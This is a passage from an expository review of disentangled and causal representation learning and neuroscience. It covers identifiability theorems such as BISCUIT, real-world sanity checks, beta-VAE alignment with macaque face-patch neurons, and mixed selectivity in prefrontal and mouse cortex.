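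With more variables, the proof requires more varied effects. An action must either change more than a variable's average (its spread, for example) or have an effect that depends on the previous state differently for each variable. A robot arm that hits moving objects usually meets the second condition, because a collision's result depends on each object's own position and speed.

The theorem also requires distinct interaction patterns, meaning that no variable's on-off pattern can be predicted from another's. In the best case, ⌊log₂ *K*⌋ + 2 different actions are enough to identify *K* variables, so eight could be enough for 100. Earlier theorems for similar data required a number of conditions proportional to *K*. BISCUIT identified the variables accurately on three robotics-inspired data sets and did better than previous methods. In iTHOR, a simulated household with objects such as a microwave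 and a plate, it could also generate images of previously unseen states.

### A test with real light

Nearly all of these results come from simulations, often designed to match the researchers' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a real optical experiment. A light source shines through two rotating polarizing filters into a camera, and other sensors measure the light and the filter angles. A computer sets the five true factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose how these factors influenced one another, so the experiment tests assumptions about how factors produce images, but not about how factors cause one another in nature.

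The researchers tested three methods, each on data generated to suit it. They also ran each one on noise-free simulated data with the same inputs.

Contrastive causal representation learning used 60,000 images from six environments, including one with an intervention on each factor. Its MCC was 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. Five training runs also produced very different diagrams of which factors influence which. The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image, but real lights flicker and real sensors are noisy. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to this noise.

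The second method compares different kinds of measurement of the same scene and tries to recover the factors they share. It recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors, but failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, although each angle sensor measures its angle almost perfectly. The angles were hard to recover from the images because brightness depends mainly on the difference between the two angles, and only a faint halo at the edge reveals each angle separately. The images did contain the information, since a network with the same architecture could learn both angles when it had labels.

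The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences labelled with the factor that an intervention affects at each step. The variables it assigned to the factors explained on average only 9% of the factors' variance on real data and 12% on simulated data. The original researchers had selected their models with a score that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues left out this selection because they considered it unrealistic.

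Since the second and third methods did about equally badly on simulated data, noise cannot be the main reason for their failure. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good settings and consulted some of the original researchers, but they could not rule out unsuitable architectures or too little data. They argue that the field needs reliable implementations as much as new theorems. The test covers only three methods, not including BISCUIT. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *CausalVerse*, where existing methods still struggled with the complex visual content of about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of realistic simulated scenes.

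### Recovering the pose of a robot arm

Acartürk and colleagues reduced the demands on the data by proving a weaker theorem, under which a block of variables that the interventions affect can be separated from everything else, without separating every variable. An intervention may change several variables at once and need not cut them off from their causes. However, the block must include all the causes of its members, and the interventions together must have enough different effects to cover the whole block.

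They applied this to visual state estimation, recovering the six joint angles of a simulated robot arm from two camera views. For each intervention, they trained a classifier to distinguish two sets of images. The gradient of the classifier's output indicates which directions in the data the intervention affected. They then trained an autoencoder so that, in its latent space, these directions involve only the intended variables.

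In a first test, the data met all six of the usual assumptions, and the method aimed for one variable per joint. Its typical error was between 7 and 27 degrees, depending on the joint. RoboPEPP, a supervised system, had roughly comparable errors when it had labels for 5% of its training data, or about 6,500 poses. With all the labels, its typical error was 2 to 6 degrees. The new method trained without labels, but the researchers used 1,000 samples with known angles to convert its variables into joint angles before measuring the error.

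The second test used continuous videos in which the arm moved towards different goals. The arm mainly moved one joint in each environment, but the others moved too, so the data violated even the weaker theorem's conditions. With 32 latent variables, the designated block explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the penalty on effects outside the block. All 32 variables explained 67%. The block therefore held most of the information the latent variables captured about the joint angles, but a person would still have to work out how the angles are mixed within it.

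### Whether this is still unsupervised

Researchers disagree about what counts as unsupervised. Klindt and colleagues use the term for learning from unlabelled video, and Lippe and colleagues use it for BISCUIT even though it receives the actions. Locatello and colleagues call training on pairs weak supervision, and Brehmer and colleagues use the same term for training on observations from before and after an intervention. In the identifiable VAE, the additional variable can be a class label. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, used one framework to analyse supervision from labels for some factors, pairs that match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

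An animal or a robot experiences events in order and has access to its own motor commands, so it gets information about both time and actions without a labeller. In this sense, the impossibility theorem is less of an obstacle for an agent learning a world model than for a program that learns from shuffled photographs.

But a sequence is not enough for the theorems to hold. The factors must also change in sufficiently different ways, and the images must reveal all of them, which fails whenever one object hides another. In most of the experiments, nobody labelled the individual images, but researchers used their knowledge of the true factors to make the data meet these conditions. They drew pairs in which some factors stayed exactly the same, or set up a separate intervention for each joint.

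A robot in a kitchen would have to create such variety itself. Opening the refrigerator always moves the door and turns on the light inside, so the two variables have the same interaction pattern, and BISCUIT's theorem does not guarantee that the robot will learn to separate them. The robot would first have to press the light switch in the door frame while the door stays open.

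## Beta-VAE variables and single face neurons in macaques

*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared the latent variables of beta-VAEs with macaque neurons that respond to faces, to see whether single neurons encode single factors. If they did, at least one system would have reached something like a disentangled representation without labels, whether through learning or evolution.

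### The axis code for faces

The neurons are in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region that primates use to recognise objects. It contains several patches whose cells respond more to faces than to other things, including one called AM (anterior medial). In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao proposed a simple rule for these cells, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as

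*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

Here *r* is the cell's response, **f** is a list of features of the face, **c** holds one weight per feature, and *c*₀ is a constant. Some features describe the face's shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and others describe its texture after shape has been removed. The weights define a direction in the space of faces, called the cell's preferred axis. Suppose a cell has weight 3 for face width and 4 for the distance between the eyes. Widening the face by 4 units while moving the eyes 3 units closer together leaves the response unchanged, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0.

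*The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Rossion and Taubert, 2017), a commentary on the original study, rejected that study's claim to have "cracked the code" of face recognition. Researchers had long known that these cells fire at different rates for different faces, and had already proposed that whole populations of cells encode identity.

The axis code also leaves open whether a person could interpret individual cells. A preferred axis can point in any direction, including one that mixes width, eye distance and skin texture in a combination that has no name. In the earlier work, explaining one cell took about six features on average, and these came from landmarks placed on the photographs by hand. Higgins and colleagues asked whether a model could find features without such landmarks, and whether one of those features would be enough to explain a cell.

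### Scoring one neuron against one variable

Higgins and colleagues reused recordings from 159 AM neurons in two macaques. The animals had looked at 2,100 greyscale photographs of faces, all seen from the front and without beards, hats or strong expressions. Each photograph appeared three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time, and a neuron's response was the number of spikes it fired between 50 and 350 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. The researchers trained their models on mirror images of the same faces.

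Because a linear regression can predict a neuron equally well from entangled variables, they took the completeness score from DCI, put neurons in the place of the true factors, and called the result alignment:

1. Predict each neuron's response from all the latent variables with a lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero.
2. Divide the size of each weight by the total for that neuron, which gives each variable a share.
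3. Subtract the scaled entropy of the shares from 1, as in DCI.
4. Average over the neurons, counting those with larger total weights more.

With ten latent variables, the scores for a single neuron would be:

| How the weights are shared | Alignment |
|---|---|
| All on one variable | 1 |
| 90% on one, 10% on another | 0.86 |
| Evenly over two | 0.70 |
| Evenly over five | 0.30 |
| Evenly over all ten | 0 |

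The score does not measure how accurate the predictions are or whether many neurons depend on the same variable, so a model with a single working variable could score 1. To guard against this, the researchers excluded models that explained unusually little of the neurons' activity. They also counted how many different variables best matched at least one neuron, and found more variety in beta-VAEs than in any other model.

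### How the models compared

The researchers trained 400 beta-VAEs with 50 latent variables each, using 40 values of β and ten seeds per value. They kept the 51 models with the highest UDR scores, which depend only on agreement between runs, not on the neural recordings.

As a benchmark, Higgins and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 50 neurons and measured how well these aligned with all 159. The subsets scored below 1, which the team attributes to redundancy, since several neurons respond in similar ways. The beta-VAEs did about as well as the subsets, with no reliable difference.

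Beta-VAE variables matched single neurons better than every alternative, including a plain autoencoder and an ordinary VAE with the same architecture and training images, PCA, ICA, the hand-built features from the earlier work, and VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people from nearly a million labelled photographs. A random model with equally many zero weights also scored lower, so sparse weights alone don't explain the result. The comparison favours beta-VAE somewhat, because the researchers chose the beta-VAEs for disentanglement and the autoencoders for their performance on their own training objectives. It shows how closely neurons align with well-disentangled models, which a typical training run may not produce.

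The correlation between alignment and UDR was 0.96 across all 400 beta-VAEs. A higher β leaves fewer latent variables in use, which could affect both scores, but the relationship also held among models trained with the same β.

In another test, the researchers paired each latent variable with one neuron and used that neuron alone to estimate the variable's value for 62 faces that were not in the models' training data. The model's decoder then generated pictures of the faces from these estimates. The best-disentangled beta-VAE needed 12 neurons. An ordinary VAE needed 27 to produce pictures that 300 human judges rated about equally good, and a plain autoencoder needed 30 and produced worse ones. The decoder had already learned what faces generally look like, so the neurons only had to provide information about how each face differed.

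Single variables match single neurons much less completely than the alignment scores may suggest. Only about 10% of the neurons had one beta-VAE variable that explained more than half as much of their response as all 50 hand-built features together. The beta-VAE also explained less of the population's activity than most of the alternatives. The information it encoded overlapped strongly with what the neurons encoded, but a dozen or so variables cannot describe every difference between faces.

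### Mixing the neurons

If the variables match individual neurons, and not just the information in the population, the match should get worse when the neurons' responses are mixed together. Higgins and colleagues created artificial neurons, each a weighted average of all 159 real ones with random positive weights. Alignment fell steeply, both for the beta-VAEs and for the subsets of real neurons. On the artificial neurons, the beta-VAEs scored almost as low as the random sparse model had on the real ones.

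This is a weaker test than a random rotation would have been, because averages with positive weights resemble one another. Even if the real neurons were uncorrelated, two of the artificial neurons would have a correlation of about 0.64, and each would depend on every real neuron. A rotation would have kept uncorrelated neurons uncorrelated, and would have tested more directly whether the neurons' own axes are special. The result shows that beta-VAE variables fit real neurons better than they fit broad averages.

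### What people called the variables

Higgins and colleagues also tested whether people could tell what the variables meant. They showed 300 people how changing each of 11 latent variables altered two faces. Participants chose a description from a menu of 17 options, including age, gender, smiling, eye size and "none of the above".

On average, 32.1% of the participants chose the most popular label for a variable, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement exceeded 30% for six of the 11 variables and ranged from 70.5% for the clearest to 10.9% for the least clear, which was no higher than chance.

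Some of this disagreement is harmless, such as the votes split between eye distance and eye size, which are easy to confuse. But votes were also split between gender and hair length, and between age and hair density. These are different properties, so those variables may have mixed them. Choosing from a menu was also easier than naming a variable from scratch, because the menu consisted of descriptions that six people in a pilot study had already picked for these variables.

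The clearest variables can reasonably be called interpretable. For the set as a whole, the study supports only the claim that people agree on labels more often than chance. It did not test whether a label lets someone predict a variable's value for a new face, which a programmer would need in order to use the variable. Higgins and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to the small training set, and report that a more suitable collection of faces yielded at least twice as many disentangled variables.

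More data did not remove the problem. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) trained a FactorVAE with 24 latent variables on photographs of celebrities. Soulos and Isik inspected the variables themselves, agreed on labels for 16, and considered the other eight entangled. Some of the 16 shared a label, with three called "hair" and two called "background", and another was labelled with two features, "lighting/face width".

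Soulos and Isik then used the variables to predict brain scans of four people who had each looked at about 8,000 faces. In two face-selective areas, the predictions were about as good as those of an ordinary VAE and better than those of VGG-Face. This suggests that disentangling the variables did not reduce accuracy much. It does not suggest that the brain uses the same variables, because each prediction was a linear combination of all 24, which can undo a rotation of the variables, and each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons.

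The labels made the results easier to interpret. Lighting and image tone predicted activity in an area towards the back of the brain, while smiling and skin tone predicted activity further forward. The entangled variables also carried some information about whose face it was, but added little to what the labelled variables provided.

### Later recordings from the face patches

*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* tested AM neurons with altered photographs of macaques, with the eyes, mouth, head and body swapped between individuals. The neurons responded mainly to single local features and hardly at all to particular combinations. This fits the idea that separate neurons track separate factors, but those factors may not be the ones people named, such as gender and age, which affect many parts of a face at once. A neuron that seems to track gender in ordinary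 photographs might be responding to the eyebrows, and only altered images could reveal the difference.

A more serious complication is that a neuron's preferred axis can change within a fraction of a second. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They recorded from AM and from an earlier face patch, ML, and calculated each cell's preferred axis separately from its responses to faces and to objects. The two axes should agree if a cell always encodes the same feature, but averaged over the whole response, they were essentially uncorrelated.

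The timing of the cells' responses explained why. For about the first 100 milliseconds, ML cells used the same axis for faces as for objects, and it pointed towards images that look like faces. The axis for faces then reversed along the main dimensions in less than 20 milliseconds, and the cells began to respond to finer features that distinguish one face from another. Objects caused no such switch. AM cells behaved similarly but somewhat later, and the axis clearly reversed in 57% of them.

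Shi and colleagues did not test beta-VAE, so their results don't refute the earlier study. But Higgins and colleagues had counted all spikes between 50 and 350 milliseconds, so they combined the responses before and after the switch. A dictionary that gave each AM neuron one meaning would be wrong for part of most responses to faces. It would need separate entries for the early and late responses, and for faces and other objects.

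### Other areas and other images

The closest follow-up to the alignment result is *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* (Vafaii, Yates and Butts, 2023). It used recordings from 141 neurons in a different part of the visual system, area MT, which processes motion. The models were trained on simulated patterns of movement across the retina, caused by a moving observer and a moving object. Some were ordinary VAEs, and others arranged their latent variables in 21 groups, each depending on the ones before it.

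All the models predicted the neurons about equally well, with correlations around 0.5, but the hierarchical ones aligned much better with single neurons. Even a hierarchical autoencoder with no KL term aligned better than a non-hierarchical one. The value of β had a small effect compared with the architecture. Vafaii and colleagues calculated the regression weights differently, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for faces. Still, their results suggest that the close link between disentanglement and alignment in AM may depend on the kind of model and image.

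Axis codes also occur in humans and for objects other than faces. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found them at 41% of the visually responsive recording sites in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right. One site's responses changed steadily from natural to artificial objects. In macaque area V4, which passes information to the inferotemporal cortex, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes neurons whose axes combine colour, texture, curvature and object structure in arbitrary ways. It is still unknown whether a small set of shared features underlies these axes.

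### Whether the neurons' axes are arbitrary

A population of neurons could hold the same information along many sets of axes, just as the ball and the box can be described by their two positions or by the sum of those positions and the distance between them. If the axes were arbitrary, two animals would probably use different ones, and a match between one model's variables and one animal's neurons would mean little.

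In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared the axes directly, using several kinds of recordings from different brain systems. The axes were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images.

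At least one obvious property of artificial networks favors some axes over others. The networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that this breaks the symmetry under rotation. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes. For example, the common ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

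These findings make the match in AM more credible, but they don't show that each shared axis represents one meaningful factor. As with UDR, different brains and networks could all learn the same mixture of factors. Khosla and colleagues report that the shared axes allow fewer active neurons, more efficient wiring and better generalization, but an axis could have these advantages without representing anything a person could name.

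### Separate directions without separate neurons

A brain can also keep factors apart without giving each one its own neurons. Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured this with a score called factorization. For a given factor, such as an object's position, it is

factorization = 1 − (variance the factor causes along the directions that other factors use) / (all the variance it causes)

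If position and identity each change the population's activity along a single direction, and the two directions are perpendicular, the factorization score is 1. At an angle of 60 degrees it is 0.75, and if the directions coincide it is 0. If one neuron's response is identity plus position, and another's is identity minus position, changing identity shifts both responses equally, while changing position shifts them by equal and opposite amounts. The directions are perpendicular, so factorization is 1. But each neuron depends equally on both factors, so its alignment score is 0.

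Lindsey and Issa analysed recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in the inferotemporal cortex, made while macaques looked at 64 objects in varying positions and against varying backgrounds. Object identity was more factorized from position and background in the inferotemporal cortex than in V4. To test whether this factorization helps a linear decoder identify objects, they altered the data so that differences between objects lay along the same directions as changes in position and background, while keeping the amount of each kind of variation the same. The decoder then became much worse at identifying the objects.

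Lindsey and Issa also tested many artificial networks on 4,000 images that varied in lighting, background, viewpoint and object pose. Networks that factorized these properties more strongly tended to better predict brain activity and behaviour across 12 data sets from monkeys and humans. Discarding information about pose or viewpoint was not associated with better prediction. This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and they chose the factors themselves.

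Factorization is a less demanding goal than disentanglement, and the evidence for it covers more kinds of images and more of the visual system than the evidence from AM. It is also less useful for interpreting neurons. Lindsey and Issa note that the same factorization score could arise if each neuron encoded one factor, if separate regions encoded different factors, or if every neuron mixed several, as many do in the prefrontal cortex. A linear decoder can work equally well in all three cases, but a person interpreting a mixed population would first need to know which combinations of neurons to read.

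## Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Some neurons in the face patches at least roughly followed a single variable. Such neurons are rare in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps keep track of rules, plans and recent events. Most neurons there respond to combinations of variables, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. A mixed neuron is hard to label, but it can make some tasks much easier for the cells that receive its signals.

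### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose an animal gets juice after seeing a blue square or a green diamond, but not after a green square or a blue diamond. Neither colour nor shape alone predicts the juice. This rule is an exclusive-or (XOR), because juice follows if the object is blue or a diamond, but not both.

Suppose also that one neuron fires 10 spikes per second for blue objects and none for green ones, while another fires 10 for diamonds and none for squares. A linear readout multiplies each rate by a weight, adds the results and predicts juice if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights solves the problem. The green square gives a total of zero, so the threshold cannot be negative. The totals for the blue square and the green diamond must each exceed it. But the total for the blue diamond is the sum of those two totals, so it exceeds the threshold too, and the readout wrongly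 predicts juice.

Adding a third neuron that fires 5 spikes per second for blue diamonds only solves the problem. The readout can now add the first two rates and subtract four times the third:

| Object | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | Combination neuron | Readout | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Blue square | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| Green diamond | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes |
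| Blue diamond | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | no |

The third neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity because its response is not the sum of a colour effect and a shape effect. A neuron that only added the two effects would have linear mixed selectivity and would not help, since the readout can already add them.

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that nonlinear mixing also helps a brain transmit information reliably even though individual neurons are unreliable.

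### Dimensionality and generalization

We can plot each object in the table as a point whose coordinates are the neurons' firing rates. The dimensionality of the representation is the number of independent directions in which the points vary. With only the colour and shape neurons, the four points are the corners of a square, so the dimensionality is 2. Adding the combination neuron moves one corner off the plane of the square, which raises the dimensionality to 3.

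Shattering dimensionality measures how many ways a linear readout can divide the points. Four objects can form two pairs in three ways: by colour, by shape or by whether juice follows. A linear readout can make two of these divisions on the flat square and all three once the corner is lifted. Some researchers report the fraction of divisions a readout can make, and others report its average accuracy over all of them.

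A decoder may divide the conditions correctly without having found anything that generalizes to new ones. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a stricter test, cross-condition generalization, in which a linear decoder is trained on some conditions and tested on others. In the table, a decoder trained to distinguish blue from green on the squares alone also classifies the diamonds correctly. A decoder trained to predict juice from the squares learns that blue means juice, and gets both diamonds wrong. Colour, shape and juice can all be decoded, but only colour and shape generalize.

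Bernardi and colleagues call a variable abstract if it generalizes better than it would if the points were in random positions. As the example shows, a population can have both abstract variables and the highest possible shattering dimensionality.

Rotating all the points together changes neither generalization nor Lindsey and Issa's factorization score, so a population can be orderly even if every neuron mixes colour and shape.

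### High dimensionality in a memory task

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from more than 200 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two pictures, drawn from a set of four, and their order. In one version of the task they judged whether a second sequence was the same, and in the other they picked out the two pictures in the right order. With 12 possible ordered pairs and two versions of the task, there were 24 conditions.

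The estimated dimensionality was close to the maximum possible with 24 conditions. If the neurons had only added up separate effects of the first picture, the second picture and the version of the task, the dimensionality could have been at most about a third as high. Rigotti and colleagues also altered the data to remove every neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task. A decoder could still recover that aspect from the population, so checking the neurons one at a time would have missed it.

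When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality of the neural activity fell, even though a decoder could still identify the pictures. This suggests that they needed the combinations as well as the separate pieces of information, but a correlation with errors cannot prove it.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* found a similar effect in navigating mice, using an actual exclusive-or. The mice had to combine two visual cues to decide which way to turn. When they turned the wrong way, each cell in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, carried on average 86% less information about the combination.

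### Mixed neurons with orderly directions

Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the prefrontal code, despite its high dimensionality, has structure that a person could find. They used 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, 629 in the hippocampus and the rest in two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

The monkeys saw one of four familiar images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image switched without warning, and later it switched back. Each set of rules was a context, and in the trials analysed, nothing on the screen showed which context applied. Once the monkeys had discovered a switch with one image, they usually responded correctly to the other images straight away, so they had learned that the rules changed together.

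Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder could make most of these divisions from the activity in each area just before a new image appeared, but very few of them generalized. In all three areas, the divisions by context and by whether the previous trial had brought a reward generalized best. The division by previous action also generalized in the two prefrontal areas, but not in the hippocampus. Few neurons responded to only one variable, and decoding the variables did not depend mainly on those neurons.

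The researchers compared the recordings with an artificial population whose eight conditions formed the corners of a box, where context, reward and action each had their own direction. They adjusted the box until these three variables generalized as well as in the real data. The real populations still had higher shattering dimensionality. The monkeys' neurons represented a few variables along consistent directions, as a disentangled representation would after a rotation, but they also represented many combinations of those variables.

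This arrangement changed within a single trial. After the image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal neurons with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder trained on some conditions did no better than chance on the others. A "context direction" found before the image appeared would therefore have been unreliable afterward. Bernardi and colleagues suspect that the neurons were combining context with the image to choose a response, but they did not have enough data to check.

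When the monkeys made mistakes, generalization of context was lower in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07, but these estimates were much noisier and the drop was not significant. The data therefore do not clearly show that mistakes affected generalization more than decoding.

### Where the abstract variables come from

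Bernardi and colleagues also trained an artificial network to read handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and report whether each was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. A decoder reading the last hidden layer could make nearly all of the 35 possible divisions of the digits into two groups of four, but only the two trained divisions generalized significantly. The network learned directions for these two because its supervised training required them, so the result doesn't show that such directions would appear without labels. The monkeys had no labels for context, but their rewards depended on it.

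Two individuals can also perform a task equally well while their brains represent different variables abstractly. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista et al., 2024) describes two monkeys that followed one of two rules on each trial: look at the same target as on the previous trial, or look at the other one. Two visual cues signalled each rule. In the first monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the shape of the cue generalized best while the cue was visible, and the rule did not generalize until later. In the second monkey's, the rule generalized best and the shape did not generalize at all.

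The monkeys were equally accurate, but a new analysis of their reaction times revealed differences that matched the neural ones. Among artificial networks trained on the same task, those that reached good performance quickly resembled the first monkey, and those that learned more slowly resembled the second. Good performance therefore doesn't show which variables are easy to read from a model, and an analysis of one model may have to be redone for the next.

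### Watching two macaques learn an exclusive-or

Rigotti, Bernardi and their colleagues studied animals that already knew their tasks. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity from the first training session onward, so they could follow the neural code as it changed.

In the first experiment, two macaques saw a blue or green circle, followed by a square or a diamond. The reward followed an exclusive-or rule like the one in the table. The shapes could also be wide or narrow, which had no effect on the reward. The animals only had to keep their eyes still, and could end a trial early by looking away. As they learned, they looked away more often on trials that would bring no reward.

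The researchers recorded 376 neurons over several weeks and divided the sessions into four learning stages. They described each neuron by three numbers: how strongly its firing depended on colour, on shape and on the exclusive-or combination. Plotting these numbers gives a cloud with one point per neuron, which they compared with the clouds of two idealized populations:

- In the random population, the cloud is round. Colour, shape and their combination are equally easy to decode, and no direction stands out.
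- In the minimal population, all the spread lies along the combination axis. A decoder can recover the combination but neither colour nor shape. Wójcik and colleagues derived this population by looking for good performance with as little firing as possible.

In the first stage, the researchers could not distinguish the real cloud from the random one. By the fourth, the real cloud had moved away from the random one and towards the minimal one. Decoders became worse at recovering colour, shape and width, but no worse at recovering the combination. Their average accuracy over all 35 divisions of the eight conditions fell. The share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the conditions differed most, rose from 0.47 to 0.58.

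Late in training, the macaques' neurons also began to represent the combination itself along a direction that generalized across the other features. In the table above, by contrast, a decoder trained on squares fails on diamonds because it has only learned about colour.

This direction might have reflected something simpler, because once an animal can predict the reward, its neurons may respond to the expected juice or to preparations for drinking it. Wójcik and colleagues therefore reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched. This rule is also an exclusive-or, but both answers could earn a reward. Learning again moved the code towards the minimal population.

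### The same rule with new colours

The second experiment addressed the same problem by examining activity before the animal could predict the reward. It added pink and khaki circles to the original blue and green. Each colour indicated which shape would bring a reward, so the four colours formed two contexts, each with one old and one new colour. Until the shape appeared, the animal could know the context but not whether it would get juice.

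In the first stage, the neurons mainly distinguished the old colours from the new ones, which the researchers interpret as a response to novelty. In the second stage, the cloud was again consistent with random mixing. In the third and fourth, it moved towards the pattern expected of a population that encodes only context. Decoders became worse at telling old colours from new ones, while context stayed equally easy to decode.

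The neurons also came to represent context more similarly for the two pairs of colours. Wójcik and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron distinguished blue from green and the two new colours from each other. Across neurons, the correlation between these measurements was −0.15 in the first stage, not significantly different from zero, and 0.37 in the fourth. For shape, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.48. The exclusive-or combination already generalized to the new colours in the first stage, perhaps because the shapes had stayed the same.

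Even after weeks of learning, a label based on one neuron's response to the old colours, blue and green, would have been a poor guide to its response to the new ones, pink and khaki. A correlation of 0.37 means that the first response predicts only about 14% of the variance in the second, although noisy measurements probably account for part of the mismatch. A direction across the whole population carried over well, since a decoder trained on one pair of colours was about as accurate on the other pair as a decoder trained on that pair directly.

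The study followed only two animals, and the researchers moved the electrodes before every session to record new neurons. The results therefore describe how the population changed, but cannot show that any particular neuron went from random mixing to following the rule. The researchers also assessed randomness using only the three or so variables they chose, so the neurons may have been orderly in other respects.

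### How common specialized neurons are in mice

Prefrontal cortex might be unusual, since it handles many kinds of tasks. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues examined recordings of over 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions in mice. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. In some blocks of trials the image usually appeared on the left, and in others on the right.

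The researchers estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the movement of the wheel and whiskers, and the reward. If a region had specialized groups of neurons, these estimates would form separate clusters. A clustering algorithm will find clusters even in data that has none, so the researchers compared each region with artificial data drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with the same mean and correlations.

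Of the regions with enough suitable neurons for the test, only three had significant clusters: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and part of the primary somatosensory area, which processes touch. Even in these regions, the clusters did not each correspond to a single variable. In the visual area, for example, they depended on whisker movement, contrast, the mouse's choice and the side where images usually appeared.

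Shattering dimensionality was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region. This measure is the fraction of divisions that a decoder could make with at least 65% accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with Bernardi and colleagues' averages. It also covers only the conditions that each region distinguished, which numbered from 5 to 16.

Posani and colleagues point out that high dimensionality is easy to obtain, because a network with random connections and suitable settings often has it before any learning. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped produce the recordings but not the analysis, makes a related point in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. She argues that a less structured brain is easier to organize because its nerve fibres do not need such precise targets.

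The result does not contradict the changes that Wójcik and colleagues found in macaques. Their minimal population is a single Gaussian cloud, stretched along one axis. Posani and colleagues' test would find no clusters in it, even though every neuron follows the same variable. A lack of clusters rules out distinct groups of specialized neurons, but all the neurons can still share a preferred direction.

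Other recordings do contain clusters. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* applied a similar test to neurons from medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex and found that both populations differed clearly from a random mixture. Whether clusters appear may depend on the task and on how researchers describe each neuron's response. In *GAC update* (Khosla, Benna and colleagues, 2026), researchers from several sides of this debate attribute part of the apparent conflict to inconsistent definitions of terms such as mixed selectivity and disentangled coding.

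### What this means for reading a brain-like model

A model organized like these areas would be very hard to interpret one unit at a time. Stefano Fusi, a senior researcher on the mouse study, draws the same conclusion about brains. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, he rejects the image of a machine in which every gear has an exact purpose "that we can attach a label to".

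Directions across the whole population are more promising, but all these studies used labels to find them. A decoder could learn the direction for context because the researchers labeled each trial with its context. Bernardi and colleagues could also check every way to split their conditions into equal halves, because there were only 35. Five features with two values each would make 32 conditions and about 300 million such splits, most of which would mean nothing to a person. Keeping only the splits that generalize would narrow the search considerably, since few do, but someone would still have to find them and work out what they mean.

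Waiting until learning has settled might help if the model has only one task. Rigotti and Bernardi's monkeys were well trained, yet their prefrontal codes remained high-dimensional. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that their own results differ because of how the animals were trained. Their animals faced one fixed rule from the start, and width was never relevant to the task. In many other experiments, animals learn a task in parts, or a feature matters only in some blocks, so they have a reason to keep encoding features that are irrelevant at the moment. A world model that has to support many different goals is closer to this second case.

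Even in the simple case, as the animals learned the exclusive-or rule, colour and shape both became harder to decode and the code concentrated on the combination that predicted juice, so learning did not leave separate variables for the two features. The combination variable is easy to understand and would be useful for predicting what the animal expects. But it describes what the object means for the task, and doesn't indicate whether the object was blue.

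## When energy-saving, non-negative neurons separate variables

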